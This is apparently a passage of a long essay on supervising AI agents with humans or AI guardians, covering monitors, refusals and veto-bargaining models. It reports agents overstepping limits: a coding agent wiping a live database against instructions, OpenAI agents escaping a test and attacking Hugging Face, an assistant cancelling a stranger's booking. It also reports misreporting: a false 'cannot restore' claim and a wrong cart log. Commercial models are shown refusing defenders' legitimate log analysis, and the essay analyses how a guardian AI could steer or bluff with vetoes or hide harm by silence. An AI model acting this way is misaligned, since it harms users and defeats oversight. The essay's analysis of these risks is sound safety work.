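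If the same pattern holds for agents, a supervisor who corrects a more capable agent whenever she disagrees will often make its work worse. That is a reason to limit what she decides, but not to remove her. The experiments mostly measured average accuracy, and a supervisor who slightly lowers an agent's average accuracy could still be worth having if she prevents one disaster. The experiments also predate today's agents, and few involved a person with a veto over a long series of actions.

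### When could someone have stopped it?

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission. It then ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

Lemkin could have prevented the data loss only before the command ran, and nothing in the product made the agent wait for him. His ban on changes was only an instruction to the model. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, which protects live data even when nobody is watching the agent.

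Anthropic describes a smaller case from its own incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and deleted them, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. A more precise request could have prevented the loss. So could a confirmation step, but only if it had shown which branches would be deleted. If it had shown only the command, she might well have approved it, as users do with 97% of requests.

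In both cases, the person relied on what the agent reported. So did a participant in one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, where an agent was ordering pizza online. The agent logged that it had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed it. The basket held only two, but someone reading only the log would have had no reason to check.

An outsider with no reason to trust the agent may be a better check. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent targeted the maintainer of a software project in a way the institute considered potentially deceptive. Scientific American reports that the maintainer rejected the agent's code and that the institute found no evidence of harm. The institute declared a security incident after general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

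### Asking only when it matters

If people stop reading requests because they get too many, an obvious remedy is to send fewer and better ones. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small language model to review each action an agent proposes and either allow it, ask the user, or refuse it. Most earlier systems labelled actions only as safe or unsafe, so they could put writing to a scratch file in the same category as wiping a disk because both change files.

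The researchers collected training data by having agents carry out tasks on nine real office systems, including email, medical records and a password manager. They added tasks from existing safety tests. Two language models labelled each action, and the researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set themselves. Some examples included a short profile of the user, because a cautious person may want to be asked about an action when a more relaxed person would not.

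Safety Sentry produces a probability for each response. If refusing is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

$$\text{let the action go ahead if}\quad \frac{p_{\text{execute}}}{p_{\text{execute}}+p_{\text{ask}}}\ \ge\ \tau,\qquad\text{and ask if not}$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ produces more questions and fewer unapproved risks. The best balance was at $\tau = 0.78$ for the password manager and $\tau = 0.38$ for a system that handles support tickets.

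On 1,436 test actions, Safety Sentry chose the right response 91.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the best general-purpose model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7. It asked roughly 5% of the time when it should have let the action go ahead, and let roughly 5% of actions go ahead when it should have asked. When the user's profile changed the correct answer, Safety Sentry scored 87.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.5%.

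Part of this lead comes from Safety Sentry's training on the researchers' own labelling scheme, which the other models had not learned. On an email system excluded from its training data, its lead narrowed, with a score of 85.4% against 80.8%, and it asked when it did not need to about 16% of the time. Developers have also released stronger general-purpose models since.

A bigger obstacle is that nearly all actions in ordinary work should simply go ahead, compared with only 38% of the test actions. If Safety Sentry reviewed all 2,880 actions in the day-long example and asked needlessly about 5% of them, the user would get around 145 pointless questions, not many fewer than the 207 requests from a plain sandbox. It would be more useful if it reviewed only the 207 actions that trigger those requests. At the same error rate, it would then ask about ten needless questions a day. Chen and colleagues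 tested Safety Sentry on labelled actions rather than with users, so nobody yet knows whether people would read ten questions more carefully than 207.

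## Would a guardian suit the work that AI agents do?

Since people supervise AI agents poorly, one alternative is to swap the roles, so that the person does the work and an AI guardian blocks her dangerous mistakes. This would suit some office work quite well. Deleting files is a bit like driving towards a stopped van, because the harm happens at one moment and there is something safe to do instead. But a research report can go badly wrong without containing any single step that a guardian should have blocked. Even where a guardian would work, the person still does hours of work that an agent could have done for her.

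### What made emergency braking work

The task of automatic emergency braking (AEB) is unusually easy. A car closing on a van at 30 m/s is about to hit it whatever the driver intends, so the system can recognize the danger from the action alone. Collisions are rare, and everyone agrees on what counts as one. Braking is nearly always a safe fallback. The driver is also competent, so the guardian only has to cover her occasional lapses.

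Few office jobs meet all four conditions.

| Job | Does the harm show in the action? | Is it rare and well defined? | Is there a safe fallback? | Is the person competent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Partly. The command shows what will go, but not who still needs it | Yes | Yes, keep a recoverable copy | Usually |
| Sending a payment | Partly. The amount and account show, but a fraud may not | Mostly | Usually, hold it for a day | Usually |
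| Prescribing a drug | Partly. A wrong dose shows, but a wrong diagnosis doesn't | No | Seldom | Varies |
| Writing a research report | Seldom | No | Delay it, which corrects nothing | Varies |

Deletion has an even better fallback than driving. Instead of erasing a folder, the computer can move it to a place where the user can recover it for 30 days. A needless intervention then only uses a little storage space, so the guardian can step in at the slightest doubt. Because the fallback uses so little space, a fixed rule could apply it to every deletion without AI. The main exceptions are things that have to disappear at once, such as a leaked password.

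A payment is harder to judge. In one common fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier and asks the accounts department to change the supplier's bank details. The clerk is competent, the amount is correct, and the payment looks like last month's except for the account number. To catch the fraud, a guardian would need to know whether anyone had phoned the supplier to confirm the change. It would also have to act before the money left, because the criminal would quickly move it.

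Prescribing meets fewer of the conditions. Treatment errors are common, at least by the strict standard of the first Penda Health study. Blocking an order can also hurt the patient, as the trial of the warfarin block showed. A guardian can still catch narrow errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy.

A guardian is least suited to research reports. Suppose an analyst leaves out two odd data points, starts her graph in a convenient year and relies on a summary of a study she hasn't read. Each choice is defensible, but together they produce a false conclusion. A guardian could check that her sources exist and that her figures match them. But if it vetoed the report, the veto would come after she had finished the work and wouldn't by itself tell her which choice to change.

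### The third item in the cart

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a sequence of actions that fails even though no single step is obviously bad. In a simulated online shop, a language model had to bring a cart of seven items under a $50 budget, and could remove at most five items before checkout. One small model removed items in the order below. The last column is calculated from the prices.

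| Item removed | Total left in the cart | Lowest total still possible at checkout |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

Each removal brought the total closer to the budget, but the third, which took out the cheapest item in the cart, made the task impossible to complete by a margin of 99 cents. A guardian that blocked the purchase at checkout would prevent the overspending but leave the shopper with nothing. To save the task as well, it would have to block the third removal, which requires working out which outcomes would still be possible afterwards.

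The same problem appeared in the researchers' driving simulation. They trained one monitor to predict only whether the very next action would cause a crash, and paired it with recovery manoeuvres that worked well when used from the start. The protected driver reached its goal safely not much more often than the unprotected one, because by the time the next action would cause a crash, it was often too late to recover. AEB avoids this because its designers can calculate a stopping distance, but nobody has an equivalent formula for a misleading report.

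Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail whose only response was to stop. (In this field, a guardrail is any mechanism that checks what an AI receives or produces.) It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The simulated car reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail. Some office tasks can't be safely stopped partway either. If a guardian halts the transfer of a customer database halfway through, the company may be left with two incomplete copies.

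### A refusal is a veto

A chatbot's refusal is an example of a guardian's veto. The person decides what she wants to do, and the model, or a separate program that screens its messages, blocks one way of doing it without choosing what she does next. This veto is weaker than it looks, because she can often get the same help elsewhere. It also depends mostly on the wording of her request, which may be weak evidence of what she will do with the answer.

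Published rates of wrongful refusal are low. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that new classifiers, designed mainly to block help with weapons of mass destruction, raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The company reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, for a version described in January 2026. Both figures come from the developer and cover only one kind of safeguard. Harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones in hacking, because attackers and defenders work with the same material.

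An average can also hide a small group whose requests the safeguard nearly always handles wrongly. Suppose 100 requests in every million come from security staff studying a real attack, and a safeguard refuses all of them. Those refusals add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, so the company would think the safeguard was excellent even though it never let the security staff do this work.

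### Locked out during an attack

Something like this happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an attacker uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole attack, in many thousands of actions.

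The company published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to a chronology by the programmer Simon Willison. Liming Zhu writes for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that OpenAI had been testing the agents on a set of cybersecurity problems. They broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, inferred that another company might have the solutions, and attacked it.

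Hugging Face had detected the intrusion partly with a language model that sorts security alerts. To find out what the attackers had done, its staff wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models that other companies run and sell access to. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

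Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bao (2026) reports that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf described the blocked tool in the *Financial Times* as a commercial product built on Claude Code.

The refusals were needless interventions, but they may have followed from a sensible rule. Suppose that one in 100 people who submit such a log is an attacker, and that helping an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as turning away a defender. The threshold rule for needless and missed interventions then tells the safeguard to refuse whenever the chance of an attacker exceeds about 0.1%. The chance here is 1%, so it should refuse everyone who submits such a log. The rule goes wrong if turning away a defender does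 more harm than the designers assumed, and a company in the middle of a break-in is the most likely to suffer that harm. Hugging Face also pointed out that no usage policy restrained the attacker.

Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost, and it had an alternative ready, so the case is better evidence of a risk than of a large harm. The company wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Wolf went further and called for open models built specially for defence. These would help defenders, but attackers could download them too.

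A better remedy might be to tell the guardian more about who is asking. PromptArmor's *how openai hacked hugging face* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both give vetted defenders access to models with looser safeguards. But defenders have to be vetted before the emergency, and the access often covers only some of a provider's models. PromptArmor is unsure whether such access would have solved Hugging Face's problem.

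### The work a guardian leaves to the person

Refusals interrupt a few people, but the larger drawback of relying on guardians is that somebody still has to do the job. A driver with automatic emergency braking still drives every mile, and a clerk still has to prepare the payments that an AI checks.

The **time horizon** of an AI model gives a rough idea of how much work this means. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines it as the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

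Suppose a programmer has a 27-hour task that an agent would complete properly half the time. Briefing the agent and checking the result take her four hours. If the result is bad, she throws it away and does the task herself. The average saving is

$$\text{hours saved}=pH-c=0.5\times 27-4=9.5$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success, $H$ the hours the task takes a person, and $c$ the hours she spends briefing and checking. A guardian might prevent some of her mistakes, but she would work the full 27 hours.

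The calculation assumes she can tell a good result from a bad one. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to fix most of the hidden defects, so some of those 9.5 hours would come with errors she never sees.

The 27-hour figure should also be treated with caution. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that its human times resemble those of a new hire, not someone who already knows the project. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

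Everyday work is messier than a test. The investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that this length was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These results are a good reason to doubt that agents could already take over 27 hours of any job. They aren't comparable with the 27-hour figure, though, because an 80% success rate is a stricter test than 50% and because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a separate index of model ability.

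For a research report, the saving may be small or negative. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its staff could use. According to Faisal, none of the designs was good enough, though the best rating had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

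This weakness isn't much of a reason to prefer a guardian, because a model that cannot judge whether a report is good will also struggle to notice when a person's report is bad. A guardian can judge results that are easy to check too, but those are also the tasks where it leaves the most work undone.

Companies are selling agents that carry out tasks themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises a calendar, and installs and tests software. It says customers can delegate "with greater confidence". Toyota could offer Guardian to people who enjoy driving, but very few people enjoy updating customer records.

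### Where a person should keep the job

Using a guardian takes much less human labour if people keep only a few important decisions. Suppose an accounts office sends 500 payments a day, ten of them very large, and a clerk needs six minutes to prepare each one. Preparing them all takes 50 hours of work a day. If people prepare the ten large payments with a guardian's help and agents handle the other 490, the people's share takes one hour a day.

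Another advantage of the arrangement is that a clerk who prepares a payment has to find out what it is for, which she might not do if she only approved it. Ten decisions a day also produce few false alarms. The German mammography study similarly had few alerts, and the radiologist had formed her own view before seeing one.

Reserving the important decisions for people requires knowing in advance which ones are important, and size is an imperfect guide. A thief who knows that people handle payments above £50,000 will ask for £49,000 several times. The agent that deleted the wrong code branches at Anthropic was doing what looked like routine tidying. A clerk who sees only the ten largest of 500 payments may also lose the sense of what is normal that she needs to judge them well. So the case for keeping people in charge is strong for decisions that are plainly large, such as a hospital's choice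 to operate or a company's choice to delete its only backup, but these make up very little of agents' daily work.

### When one AI acts and another can block it

For the rest, developers are turning to the arrangement in the fourth row of the first section's table, in which one AI does the work and another can stop it. The automatic reviewers in Codex and Claude Code are early versions of this arrangement.

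This mixed design saves labour as the supervised doer does, but the agent still makes its own mistakes, at machine speed. Like any guardian, the AI watching it doesn't get bored but needs a threshold, a definition of harm and a fallback action. Needless interventions matter less than they would with a person, because a blocked agent tries another route rather than losing patience and switching the guardian off. However, that route may be one the guardian wasn't built to recognise. The person also gets no practice, which is a problem if the two AIs ever hand her something they cannot resolve.

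Most such guardians only block, but Pandya and colleagues, who include Bajcsy and Fisac, built ReGuard, a safety filter for text that steers the agent back to safety. They define a safety margin by results, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the budget minus the cart's total. A small language model then learns by trial and error in a simulator how large a margin it can still preserve after each possible action. The same training produces the monitor, which decides when to step in, and the fallback, which steers the agent, so the monitor learns to step in while the fallback still has time to work. ReGuard needs no access to the agent's inner workings, and the researchers used one copy with three different models.

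In the driving simulation, the car reached its goal safely 77.3% of the time under ReGuard's control. The figure was 85.2% for a guardrail with perfect knowledge of the car's surroundings and 39.5% for GPT-5, which had little time to reason and no special training. ReGuard rarely judged an action dangerous when a safe recovery was possible. But it recognised only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover, so it overestimated its ability to rescue the car.

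It stood out less in the shop, where it kept seven of eight carts within budget. GPT-4o did the same without any training for the task. The small models managed only four or five, but with just eight carts, even that difference could be luck.

The researchers also tested ReGuard as an adviser to a driver played by another language model. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a second simulated driver, which listened only to advice that sounded urgent, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to put the important word in capitals. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to make it. It also spoke up at 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second, so often that real drivers would soon stop listening.

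ReGuard relaxes one of the four conditions, since the harm no longer has to be visible in a single action. It still needs a precise definition of harm and a simulator that shows when harm has occurred. A company could build such a simulator for deletions by running agents on copies of its data, but nobody has one that shows whether a research report will mislead its readers.

### A guardian without goals

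Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a guardian that could judge actions no simulator covers. His Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would estimate what is true and the likely results of a proposed action. Bengio and colleagues suggested in a 2025 paper that it could guard an ordinary agent by blocking any action whose estimated probability of serious harm exceeds a set limit.

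A guardian that is itself a capable agent might have aims that conflict with its job, or might cooperate with the agent it is supposed to check. ReGuard doesn't address this problem. A system that only predicts is meant to avoid it, because without goals it would have no reason to do either.

Zhu gives an example of how such a check might work. An Australian asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant found that the booking software did not enforce its own limits, and when the user asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled another member's reservation. Nobody had thought to forbid that, but a supervisor that read the plan beforehand would only have had to recognise that cancelling a stranger's booking was wrong, which is far easier than predicting every trick.

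This works if the plan describes what the agent will do, and if the harm is as plain as a stranger's lost place in a gym class. For subtler plans, the Scientist AI would need to understand the consequences about as well as the agent does, and someone would still have to decide what counts as serious harm. Its estimates would also be hardest to test for the unprecedented actions that matter most. Blocking the plan would have left the gym-goer on the waiting list, which is fine, but a guardian that can only block actions could not steer a car.

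Scientist AI still appears to be a research programme that companies cannot yet use to guard their agents. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it, and Zhu, writing after the Hugging Face attack, called Scientist AI a proposal.

If agents behaved better, a guardian would have fewer dangerous actions to stop. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is only one test, run by the developer, of a failure it already knew about. If dangerous actions become rarer, a larger share of a guardian's interventions will be mistaken, even if its accuracy stays the same.

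The two AIs may also miss the same danger, as BlueCruise and the emergency brakes did in the Ford crashes. This could happen with two language models trained on much the same text. CSIRO therefore wants to combine AI supervisors with other kinds of checks, including fixed software rules, actions that people can reverse, and human approval for critical steps.

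## What power does a veto give, and who should be able to override it?

An AI with the wrong aims usually does less damage if it can only veto, because a single veto just keeps things as they are. This protection weakens if the AI can veto as often as it likes, and it fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Someone therefore has to be able to override the AI. The obvious choice is the person it just blocked, but that person may be impaired or mistaken, such as a driver who is drunk or pressing the wrong pedal.

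### Proposing and vetoing

Political scientists have a standard model of the difference between proposing and vetoing. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies what happens when one side, the **agenda setter**, makes a proposal that the other can only accept or reject. One of its examples is school budgets in Oregon, where voters had to approve any budget above a legal amount that depended partly on what the district had spent in 1916. If they refused, the district fell back on that amount. The model predicts that where the amount was very low, officials could ask for more than most voters wanted and still get approval.

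The same model applies to one person and one AI. Suppose a manager and an AI are deciding how much to change an advertising budget. Doing nothing leaves the budget as it is, the manager's ideal is a rise of £1,000, and the AI's ideal is a rise of £3,000. Each prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal.

If the AI proposes and the manager may veto, she compares its proposal with doing nothing, which is 1 away from her ideal. She will accept anything at least that close, from 0 to 2, so the AI proposes 2 and gets it. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives the general rule that if the fallback is $q$ and the veto holder's ideal is a higher number $p$, she accepts anything between $q$ and $2p-q$.

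If the manager proposes and the AI may veto, she proposes 1. The AI would prefer 3, but 1 is closer to 3 than 0 is, so it allows the rise.

Now suppose the AI's ideal is −1, a cut. The manager vetoes any cut the AI proposes, and the AI vetoes any rise she proposes, so the budget stays at 0.

| AI's ideal | AI acts and nobody checks | AI proposes, manager may veto | Manager proposes, AI may veto |
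|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, the manager never does worse by making the proposal than by letting the AI make it, wherever the AI's ideal lies. If that ideal is 0.25, for example, she can propose a rise of 0.5 and the AI won't veto it, but if the AI made the proposal, it would offer 0.25 and she would accept.

The two designs have the same worst outcome, 0, only if the manager uses her veto properly. If she approves the AI's proposals without reading them, the AI gets 3 or −1. This is a realistic worry, because most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. When she makes the proposals herself, her protection doesn't depend on catching the AI's bad ones.

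### When doing nothing is a bad outcome

The veto looks harmless in this example because leaving a budget alone is harmless. Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that a worse fallback gives the agenda setter more power. Suppose the budget will shrink by 1 unless the manager and the AI agree on something. Failing to agree would leave her 2 away from her ideal, so she would accept a rise of up to 3, and an AI whose ideal is a rise of 3 would get everything it wants.

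A bad fallback also makes a guardian more dangerous, because an AI with an ideal of −1 can now hold the result at −1 just by using its veto. A patient is in this position when a computer blocks their prescription, as in the warfarin trial that researchers had to stop.

Romer and Rosenthal also found that voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them. If the AI in the example may raise the budget by 0.5 on its own authority, the manager gets 0.5 instead of 0 when she rejects a larger proposal. That is half a unit from her ideal, so the most she will accept falls from 2 to 1.5. Letting an agent do modest, useful work without permission can strengthen its supervisor in the same way, because she loses less by refusing the rest.

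A veto can also be powerful without appearing in the records. A manager who knows that the AI will block any rise soon stops asking for one. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can infer the strength of a veto from how often its holder uses it. A company that checks on its guardian by counting blocked actions would miss this influence.

Proposing becomes even more powerful when several people share the veto and decide by majority. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that in many settings, an agenda setter who can keep making proposals, each building on the last vote, gets her favourite outcome wherever she starts. Roughly, she can keep finding a new majority that gains a little from the next step. A single person with a firm veto is safe from this because she can reject anything worse than what she already has.

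### Steering by veto

Now suppose the guardian can veto more than once. A purchasing manager has ranked ten suppliers from best to worst, and an AI checks each purchase for fraud and legal trouble. She proposes her first choice. If the AI blocks it, she proposes her second, and so on down the list.

An AI with $k$ vetoes can reject her first $k$ choices but must accept the next one. It can also accept an earlier choice, so it effectively picks its favourite from her top $k+1$. The last column applies when the AI's preferences are independent of hers.

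| Vetoes the AI has | Worst supplier it can force on her | Average rank of the supplier she gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1st choice | 1 |
| 1 | 2nd choice | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3rd choice | 2 |
| 5 | 6th choice | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 10th choice | 5.5 |

With unlimited vetoes, the AI chooses among all ten suppliers, just as it would if it did the buying unsupervised. The manager's one defence is to buy from nobody, which works only if she can manage without a supplier.

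Vetoes are even more powerful over a sequence of decisions. If a car could block all but one of the three exits at each of ten junctions, its vetoes alone would determine which of 59,049 possible routes the driver took.

An AI might also veto a proposal it prefers to nothing, in the hope of a better offer. Cameron and McCarty work through an example that fits the advertising budget. The manager wants a rise of 1 and doesn't know whether the AI's ideal is 0.6 or 0.25. If it is 0.6, the AI prefers a rise of 1 to no rise. But suppose that after a veto she would either drop the matter or offer 0.5, which the AI would accept whichever ideal it has. Since 0.5 is much closer to 0.6 than 1 is, the AI does better on average by bluffing with a veto, as long as the chance that she drops the matter is below 60%.

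The limits of such bluffing are less clear. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that a veto holder who hides her preferences can take away much of a patient proposer's power, although the proposer keeps it under some conditions.

Emergency braking follows a fixed rule, so it cannot bluff. The worry about bluffing applies to guardians that can plan or that somebody has tampered with. But a guardian can steer the manager's choice without a plan. If it is biased and keeps flagging suppliers from one country, it will also push her toward suppliers lower on her list.

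### Limits, reasons and appeals

The table suggests limiting the number of vetoes as one safeguard. If the AI may block only two suppliers per purchase, the manager gets her third choice at worst. Boeing's revision of MCAS included a similar limit. But the third supplier may be a fraud, so once the AI has used up its vetoes, a second person should probably decide whether the purchase goes through.

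Requiring a guardian to give reasons makes its remaining vetoes harder to misuse. If it rejects six suppliers for late deliveries and then accepts a seventh with a worse delivery record, it has shown that late deliveries were not its real reason. This only works if the guardian has to name a harm that people can check, and if somebody compares its stated reasons with the choices it allowed.

An AI can also steer people through the reasons it gives for a veto. If it objects that a supplier has no insurance, the manager still decides what to do next. If it adds that it would approve supplier seven, it has made a proposal and regained some of the agenda setter's power. Cameron and McCarty note that in the American system, a president can win concessions from Congress just by threatening to veto a bill, even one the president would have signed. A guardian should therefore explain what is wrong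 with the blocked action and leave the alternatives to the person.

The manager also needs a way to appeal vetoes. Suppose she appeals every veto, and a reviewer overturns half of the unjustified ones. An AI could then steer her to her seventh choice only if six unjustified vetoes all survived appeal, which has a one in 64 chance of happening. This assumes that the reviewer judges each appeal independently. A reviewer who trusts the AI, or who must read hundreds of appeals a day, might overturn none of them.

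Appeals take time, so they work much better for blocked payments than for automatic braking. A driver whose car brakes by mistake can only complain afterwards, as the Honda owners did, and hope that a regulator acts.

### Harm by silence

None of these safeguards helps when a guardian does harm by not using its veto. An AI that checks payments could block every fraud except those that send money to one particular account, and there would be no veto of those payments to count, explain or appeal.

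Such silence would be hard to distinguish from ordinary error. The guardian in the earlier arithmetic example missed 10 dangerous actions out of 1,000. If it deliberately let through three more, the total of 13 would be well within the range expected by chance.

A guardian AI that doesn't report a fraud leaves the clerk worse off than having no guardian if she checks payments less carefully because she relies on it. People come to treat silence as a sign of safety, and she may have stopped phoning suppliers years ago. A company can test the guardian by planting fake frauds, though a capable AI might recognise the tests. A second guardian from a different maker is a better check, provided the two don't fail to report the same frauds.

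### A guardian for the whole world

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed considering a guardian with far more power than any of these, which he called an AI Nanny. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its main job would be to stop anyone from building dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, until people understood the risks better.

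The argument for it is that destruction is getting easier. If a small group can make a weapon that kills millions, stopping most such groups is not enough. The threshold rule for needless and missed interventions also supports it. If missing a plot is a million times as bad as wrongly stopping an innocent project, the guardian should step in whenever the chance of a plot exceeds about one in a million.

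Goertzel's safeguards would strongly inhibit the Nanny from changing its own goals, quickly making itself more intelligent, or doing things that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. They would also require it to hand over control within 200 years.

These are weaker than they look, because the Nanny itself would judge what the majority would oppose, and nobody outside it could hear an appeal. A guardian with unlimited vetoes over new technology would also choose among all the futures that people proposed, like the one checking suppliers. It would make many ordinary mistakes too. If it checked one action a day for each of eight billion people and wrongly stopped one in 10,000, it would interfere needlessly with 800,000 people every day. Goertzel also wanted it to help abolish disease and scarcity, so it would take action itself as well as block other people's actions.

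Jack Williamson imagined how this could go wrong in his 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town with orders "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They are polite, tireless and sincere. They take over the driving, the cooking and anything else that could hurt someone, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor built them so that nobody could tamper with their orders, and when he tries to stop them, they operate on him too. By the end, the hero sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

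The story is not evidence, but the threshold rule leads to the same result. If the designers give no weight to the freedom that a needless intervention takes away, they treat the intervention as harmless, and the threshold falls to zero. The guardian should then block any action that could cause harm, as the humanoids are designed to, and that includes almost everything people do.

A guardian deciding whether to veto an action should weigh the lost freedom against the veto, and give it more weight when the action endangers only the person taking it. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. On that view, a guardian has a much better case for stopping a drunk driver than for stopping a rock climber.

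### A foot on the accelerator

Williamson's humanoids had no override, whereas cars usually let the driver overrule almost anything. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was at home.

According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a road with a 30 mph limit. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

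KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy-area home* (2026) reports, from the arrest affidavit, that the driver was delivering food for DoorDash. The car had slowed almost to a stop when he pressed the accelerator and overrode its speed. Moments later it signalled a left turn, and he pressed harder until the pedal reached the floor. (The NTSB describes a junction where the road turns right, so the two accounts may refer to different turns.) Investigators found no sign that he braked in the last minute, and no stuck pedal or mechanical fault. He tested negative for alcohol and common street drugs.

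Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that the driver told paramedics the car had been on "autopilot". He also said he had changed the music and eventually "passed out", though medical tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack.

Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, and a court set bail at $150,000. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that he had not entered a plea by mid-July. Covering Katy's *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving* gives his next court date as 10 August. The charge remains an allegation, and the NTSB has not yet decided on a probable cause. Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* put the agency's final report 12 to 24 months away.

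The data show fairly clearly what the driver's foot did, but not why. Prosecutors point to his earlier web searches, which included "Tesla fsd too timid". Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* argues that he probably panicked and pressed the wrong pedal. The searches could explain why he hurried the car through a stop, but they explain much less well why he would hold the accelerator down for about six seconds while heading for a house. A mistake therefore seems at least as plausible as impatience.

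If the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake, the override worked against the person it was meant to serve. The accelerator in this car both controls speed and overrides the machine, so a driver can override it without meaning to. The American braking rule has the same weakness, since it lets a car withhold emergency braking when the driver presses the accelerator.

A driver sometimes needs to floor the pedal, for example to get off a railway crossing, but few emergencies require 73 mph on a residential street. A car could let the driver add a little speed with the pedal and require a second, deliberate action for anything extreme. It could also limit speed by default. Both changes would preserve the driver's authority but make her use it on purpose. In its report on the two Ford crashes, the NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers use partial automation without an active speed-assistance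 system and for letting them switch off automatic braking.

### A car that refuses to be driven

The United States has also passed a law that would let cars overrule some drivers. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA asked for technical advice at the start of 2024 but missed the November deadline for issuing the rule. In March 2026 the NTSB concluded that this failure "exposes the public to dangers posed by impaired drivers".

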